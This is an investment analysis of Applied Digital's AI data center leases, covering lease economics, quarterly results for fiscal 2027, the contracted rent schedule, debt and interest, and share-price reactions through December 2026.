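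((1 + g)^33 − 1) / ((1 + g)^18 − 1) = 12.7 / 5.4

The answer is about 3.0%, and rounding in the totals could move it by 0.15 points either way. Changing one term of the Polaris Forge 3 lease at a time shows where the increase comes from:

1. The Polaris Forge 3 lease starts at $1.40 million per MW, rises 2.4% a year and averages $1.67 million over 15 years.
2. Extending it to 18 years raises the average to $1.73 million.
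3. Raising the escalator to 3% brings the average to $1.83 million.
4. Raising the first-year rent to $1.54 million brings it to $2.00 million.

The longer term and the steeper escalator together explain about half of the increase, and a starting rent about 9.5% higher than Meta's explains the other half. Changing the starting rent first in the calculation gives nearly the same split.

Rising market rents could account for most of that difference. Another increase like the 6.7% that CBRE reported for large leases in the first half of 2026 would explain roughly two-thirds of it. The new tenant is also leasing half as much capacity as Meta did at Polaris Forge 3, which may have weakened its bargaining position. Poor credit is an unlikely explanation, because Applied Digital calls the tenant investment grade.

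Higher borrowing costs may have been another reason to ask for more rent. The extra $133,000 per MW in first-year rent would pay for about 1.3 percentage points more interest if Applied Digital borrows $9.9 million per MW, as it proposes to do at Delta Forge 1. If the new building's debt costs 8.5% and Delta Forge 1's costs 7%, the higher starting rent won't leave shareholders any better off in the first year.

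Comparing only the first 15 years of rent is fairer. Discounted at 7%, that rent is worth about $16.7 million per MW under the November lease and $14.7 million at Polaris Forge 3, a difference of about 14%. The last three years add another $2.3 million per MW. They should also help with refinancing, because five years into the lease, 13 years of committed rent would remain instead of ten.

If Applied Digital had waited until November to lease Delta Forge 1, it might have gotten a starting rent nearly 10% higher, but it would have spent seven more months building without a tenant.

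### Sites without tenants

In May, chief executive Wes Cummins said Applied Digital was marketing more than 1.7 GW of utility power at new and existing sites. Delta Forge 2 and the November lease have probably used some of it. If both drew on that 1.7 GW, and both need 1.43 MW of utility power for each megawatt of computers, about 1.2 GW is left, enough for roughly 830 MW of computers. The company may also have added sites since May.

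Harwood has the largest known potential for expansion. Oracle's right of first refusal there covers another 800 MW of critical IT load, which Fierce Network describes as the campus's full expansion potential. Power could be an obstacle, because Matthys said the first 280 MW would about double the cooperative's peak demand. At the same ratio of total power to IT load, the expansion would need about 1,120 MW more.

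A reported 1 GW site in Finland has no known lease. A site like that can take years to produce rent, if it ever does, so it adds little to the company's value today.

Applied Digital may find it easier to sign tenants than to pay for the buildings. At $12 million per MW, 830 MW would cost about $10 billion, and the company still has to finance most of the capacity it has already leased.

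## What has reached the accounts and the share price

By the end of August 2026, four months after signing the Delta Forge 1 leases, Applied Digital had recorded no rent from them. This is normal, because a landlord records rent as revenue only once it provides the space. Until handover, the promised rent appears only in a note to the accounts that lists the minimum payments due in later years.

Applied Digital's first income from a new building often comes from tenant fit-out, which it can bill while it is still installing equipment. Base rent starts at handover. At the lease's average of $1.67 million per MW a year, the first 75 MW at Delta Forge 1 would add about $31 million of recorded rent per quarter. If the company hands over that capacity by autumn 2027, the rent should first be clearly visible in results published around January 2028.

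Recorded rent can exceed the cash a tenant pays, because the company spreads rising rent evenly over the lease. In mid-2025, Applied Digital listed $81.2 million of minimum payments due in fiscal 2026 under its first two CoreWeave leases. Only the first building opened that year, and the company recorded $99.8 million of base rent on it, 23% more than the scheduled cash. Rent that rose 3% a year would produce almost the same gap, since the average yearly rent over 15 years would be 24% higher than the first year's.

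### The quarter to 31 August 2026

The table compares the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which began on 1 June 2026, with the quarter before. The earlier figures come from Applied Digital's *Form 8-K* (2026), and the later ones from reports by Scott and Prior.

| | March to May 2026 | June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $258.7 million | $341.9 million |
| AI data centers | $203.0 million | $262.6 million |
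| of which tenant fit-out | $152.4 million | $183.5 million |
| of which base rent | $44.1 million | $65.8 million |
| of which reimbursements and other | $6.5 million | $13.3 million |
| Bitcoin hosting and cloud | $55.7 million | $79.3 million |
| Operating loss | $124.8 million | $62.4 million |
| Interest, net | $10.6 million | $77.4 million |
| Loss to common shareholders, continuing operations | $110.6 million | $221.0 million |
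| Cash at end of quarter | $4.2 billion | $2.95 billion |
| Debt at end of quarter | $5.0 billion | $6.4 billion |

Base rent was only 19% of revenue, but that was about right for the capacity in service. In the earlier quarter, CoreWeave's 100 MW brought in $0.44 million per MW. At that rate, 100 MW for the whole summer quarter and another 75 MW from 30 June would bring in about $66 million. CoreWeave had 250 MW running by 1 October, so base rent for the quarter to 30 November should be around $100 million, and a much lower figure would be a bad sign.

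Fit-out supplied more than half of the revenue but probably very little of the profit. In the March to May quarter, Applied Digital earned $152.4 million in revenue from this work, which cost it $145.6 million. Fit-out revenue rises and falls with construction, so total revenue could fall even in a quarter when rent rises.

Reported interest rose by more than the new debt explains. The interest due on the company's three note issues rose by only about $26 million between the two quarters, to roughly $114 million. The reported figure differs because companies add much of the interest on an unfinished building to the building's cost, and Applied Digital also subtracts what it earns on its cash. Once a building opens, its interest counts as an expense. The same will happen at Delta Forge 1, so reported losses can understate the cost of the debt until it opens.

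According to Scott, $67.5 million of the $221.0 million loss was a paper loss on an investment, and another $41.3 million was stock compensation that shouldn't recur. Neither item is much use for judging the data centers. Investment gains can also make the results look better. In the previous quarter, the company gained $69.9 million on warrants in Babcock & Wilcox, which makes power equipment.

Applied Digital's preferred measure, an adjusted loss of one cent per share, leaves out too much. It excludes all stock compensation, which came to $219.3 million in fiscal 2026, more than twice that year's base rent. The company also didn't deduct the share of that year's results belonging to outside investors, mainly Macquarie, according to the reconciliation in its annual report. Deducting that share and the preferred dividends would turn the year's adjusted profit of $36.1 million into a loss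 of about $30 million. If the company used the same method in the summer quarter, deducting Macquarie's $60.1 million dividend alone would add about 20 cents per share to the adjusted loss.

The quarter's capital spending, which covers construction at Delta Forge 1 and all the other campuses, reached about $2.07 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital beats Q1 2027 expectations with 432% revenue surge* (2026). That is 31 times the quarter's base rent. At the same pace, the remaining $2.95 billion would last a little over four months, so the company depends on selling new notes on time.

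### Whether revenue grew by 322% or 432%

The right growth rate is 322%. *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2027 Earnings* (Pawar, 2026) compares the $341.9 million with $80.9 million a year earlier, and both figures include the cloud business. The 432% in 24/7 Wall St.'s headline comes from comparing the same $341.9 million with $64.2 million, the year-ago figure Applied Digital (2025) first published, before it put the cloud business back into its main figures.

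The same mistake appeared a quarter earlier. StockStory's *Applied Digital (NASDAQ:APLD) Reports Upbeat Q2 CY2026* (2026) reported growth of 581%, while the company reported 407%. Automated comparisons often use the figures a company originally published, so the error may recur until the old figures drop out.

Even 322% overstates the growth of the lasting business because it includes fit-out revenue. The year-ago quarter had no AI rent, and bitcoin hosting usually brings in about $38 million, so roughly $26 million of the original $64.2 million must have been fit-out revenue. Without fit-out in either quarter, revenue rose about 190%, from about $55 million to $158 million.

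### When the contracted rent is due

Applied Digital's October filing, which predates the November lease, listed $35.7 billion of minimum lease payments still to come. The figure for fiscal 2030 and 2031 is what remains after subtracting the amounts Prior reports.

| Fiscal year, ending 31 May | Minimum payments due |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $468 million |
| 2028 | $1.58 billion |
| 2029 | $2.36 billion |
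| 2030 and 2031 together | About $4.7 billion |
| After May 2031 | $26.6 billion |

Prior is right that very little of the contracted total arrives this fiscal year, but the $468 million almost certainly covers only the nine months from September, since the filing lists payments outstanding at the end of August. Adding an estimated $55 million of cash rent for the summer quarter gives about $520 million for the full year. Prior also compares the $468 million with a $41 billion total that includes the November lease, which the payment schedule does not. The $468 million is 1.3% of the schedule's $35.7 billion total.

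This year's rent will roughly cover this year's interest. Rent of $520 million leaves about $475 million after running costs. In its annual report, Applied Digital put interest for fiscal 2027 at $377.5 million on the debt it had in May, and the notes it sold in June add roughly $85 million. Little would be left for construction or head-office costs.

The $468 million is surprisingly high. CoreWeave's 250 MW should bring in about $270 million over the nine months. Scott says executives expect to have 300 MW running in North Dakota by the end of December, and the extra 50 MW might add $30 million by May. To earn the other $170 million from rent alone, Applied Digital would need about 280 MW more running from the start of January. That looks too soon, since MarketBeat reported that management expected to finish Harwood during 2027. The schedule probably includes some early payments from tenants,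 such as prepaid rent.

The later years raise a more important doubt because they fit poorly with the earlier estimate that rent at Delta Forge 1 starts at $421 million and rises 2.4% a year. The estimates for all the leases imply that tenants would pay just over $2.0 billion in fiscal 2029, the first year in which nearly all 1,410 MW should be open, but the filing lists $2.36 billion. Payments then seem to stay at about $2.35 billion a year through fiscal 2031.

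Level rent for the investment-grade tenants would fit the schedule better. With CoreWeave's rent still rising by 3%, the fiscal 2029 total would be about $2.3 billion. Meta's subsidiary would then pay about $500 million a year at Delta Forge 1 from the start, and its rent would rise by about 43% on average if it renewed. Early payments could produce a similar pattern, so the schedule doesn't prove that the rent is level. But $421 million now looks like the low end of the range for first-year rent, and $500 million is a reasonable high end.

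At the high end, each of the two buildings would earn about $36 million more in its first year after running costs. With notes at 8%, that would roughly double the $32 million left for shareholders after interest and Macquarie's dividend. But the larger jump at renewal would give Meta more reason to bargain or leave in the early 2040s.

All of this assumes that the buildings open on time. Applied Digital has put 250 MW into service over the past year, and executives expect to add more than 600 MW over the next twelve months. If they miss that target by much, the $1.58 billion for fiscal 2028 will move into later years.

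### The April gain and the $7.5 billion

The Delta Forge 1 announcement added about $1 billion to Applied Digital's market value on 23 April, according to the Miami Herald. That is roughly $3.50 a share. The lease's $7.5 billion is rent before any costs, while the $1 billion is a change in the value of what shareholders own. It is therefore wrong to conclude that investors valued the lease at only $1 billion or missed $6.5 billion of value.

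The base-term rent, discounted at 7%, was worth a little over $4 billion at signing. Running costs reduce that to about $3.7 billion, and the campus costs about $3.6 billion to build. After allowing for level rent and for construction spending spread over two years, the base term is worth at most a few hundred million dollars more than the campus costs to build. Macquarie's funds own 15% of the ordinary equity.

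So the company's market value rose by more than the profit the base term seems likely to produce. Investors may have been counting on renewals, or on more leases with the same tenant, which did follow. They may also have been relieved that a campus already under construction finally had a tenant.

Some of the lease's value was probably in the share price before 23 April. Management had already told investors it was in "advanced discussions with another investment-grade hyperscaler", including for sites in the South, according to MarketBeat. A one-day gain measures only the part of the news that investors didn't expect, plus whatever else moved the shares that day.

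### What the shares did next

The shares reached their highest close of the year on 28 May, eight days after the Polaris Forge 3 announcement. The next day they fell 4.8% to $47.28, according to Stock Analysis' *Applied Digital Corporation (APLD)* (2026). The table lists later share prices and the rent Applied Digital had signed by each date. The July price is estimated from StockStory's market value of $7.77 billion.

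| Date in 2026 | Share price | Base-term rent signed |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | $49.65 | $31.0 billion |
| 27 July | About $27 | $36.2 billion |
| 7 October | $23.81 | $36.2 billion |
| 20 November | $11.49 | $36.2 billion |
| 23 November | $13.82 | $41.6 billion |
| 4 December | $14.49 | $41.6 billion |

Between 28 May and 27 July, Applied Digital signed the $5.2 billion Delta Forge 2 lease and lost about $6.5 billion of market value. Few people would attribute that loss to the lease, and it makes just as little sense to use the April gain to value the Delta Forge 1 lease.

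The reaction to the July results is also hard to interpret. The shares fell 12% (Richmond, 2026, *Will Applied Digital Fall on Q1 Earnings Tonight After Sinking 6% Intraday?*). Revenue was more than double analysts' forecasts, and StockStory counted the adjusted profit of four cents a share as a large beat. But 24/7 Wall St. called the official loss of 39 cents a share a miss, against a forecast loss of 18 cents. Investors may have cared more about the official loss, or about how much the company still had to borrow.

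A month later the shares were up 8.4% since that report, according to *Applied Digital Corporation (NASDAQ: APLD) Surges 8.4% Post-Earnings* (Prior, 2026). If Prior counted from the price before the 12% fall, the shares had more than recovered. If Prior used the price after the fall, they were still about 5% below the earlier price.

In October, the company reported almost three times the revenue analysts expected, but its shares rose only 0.2% the next day. This suggests that investors had learned to discount fit-out revenue. The wider market also fell that day, which may have hidden part of the reaction.

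**Beta** measures how far a share has tended to move when the whole market moves by 1%, so it can help separate the effect of company news from that of market moves. Google's stock page lists an extremely high beta of 5.72 for Applied Digital. The S&P 500 fell 0.5% on 8 October, so the shares would normally have fallen by almost 3%. On that basis, the results were worth about three percentage points.

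Comparing Applied Digital with similar businesses gives a different estimate. Three bitcoin miners, MARA, Riot Platforms and CleanSpark, fell by between 4.3% and 9.2% on the same day, and Applied Digital beat them by between 4.5 and 9.4 points. But it now earns most of its revenue from AI data centers, so bitcoin miners and a beta based partly on its years as a bitcoin host are both imperfect benchmarks. The estimated effect of the results therefore ranges from almost nothing to more than 9%, depending on the benchmark.

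The shares then lost more than half their value in about six weeks, although Applied Digital had the same signed leases on 20 November as on 7 October. Worries about financing are a more likely cause. CoreWeave's bonds had fallen sharply during the autumn, and Applied Digital still had to raise money for about 800 MW. Because shareholders are paid only after all creditors, such worries can cause large swings in the share price.

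The lease of 23 November lifted the shares by as much as 31% during the day, but they closed up about 20%. The company's market value was up almost $1.1 billion at the high and about $690 million at the close. The lease's terms didn't change between the two, so the difference of more than $350 million gives some idea of how noisy a one-day reaction can be. The previous close had also been the lowest in a year, so almost any good news might have brought buyers back.

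Some of that day's commentary was about the whole industry. Prior cites Jeffrey Buchbinder, a strategist at LPL Financial, who noted that analysts expect the six largest US hyperscalers to spend more cash than they generate in both 2026 and 2027. He also expected political opposition to slow data center construction, though probably not until 2028. Both points matter to Applied Digital's chances of signing more leases, but they are little help in judging whether Meta's subsidiary will pay for Delta Forge 1.

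Analysts' price targets don't give a firmer valuation. Around early October, with the shares at $24.53, Google's page listed nine targets that ranged from $22 to $83 and averaged $60.07. Seven of the analysts rated the shares a buy and two a hold. UBS, which had started covering the company on 23 September, set a target of $38, so some of the higher targets may have been out of date. By 4 December the shares were about a third below the lowest of the nine targets.
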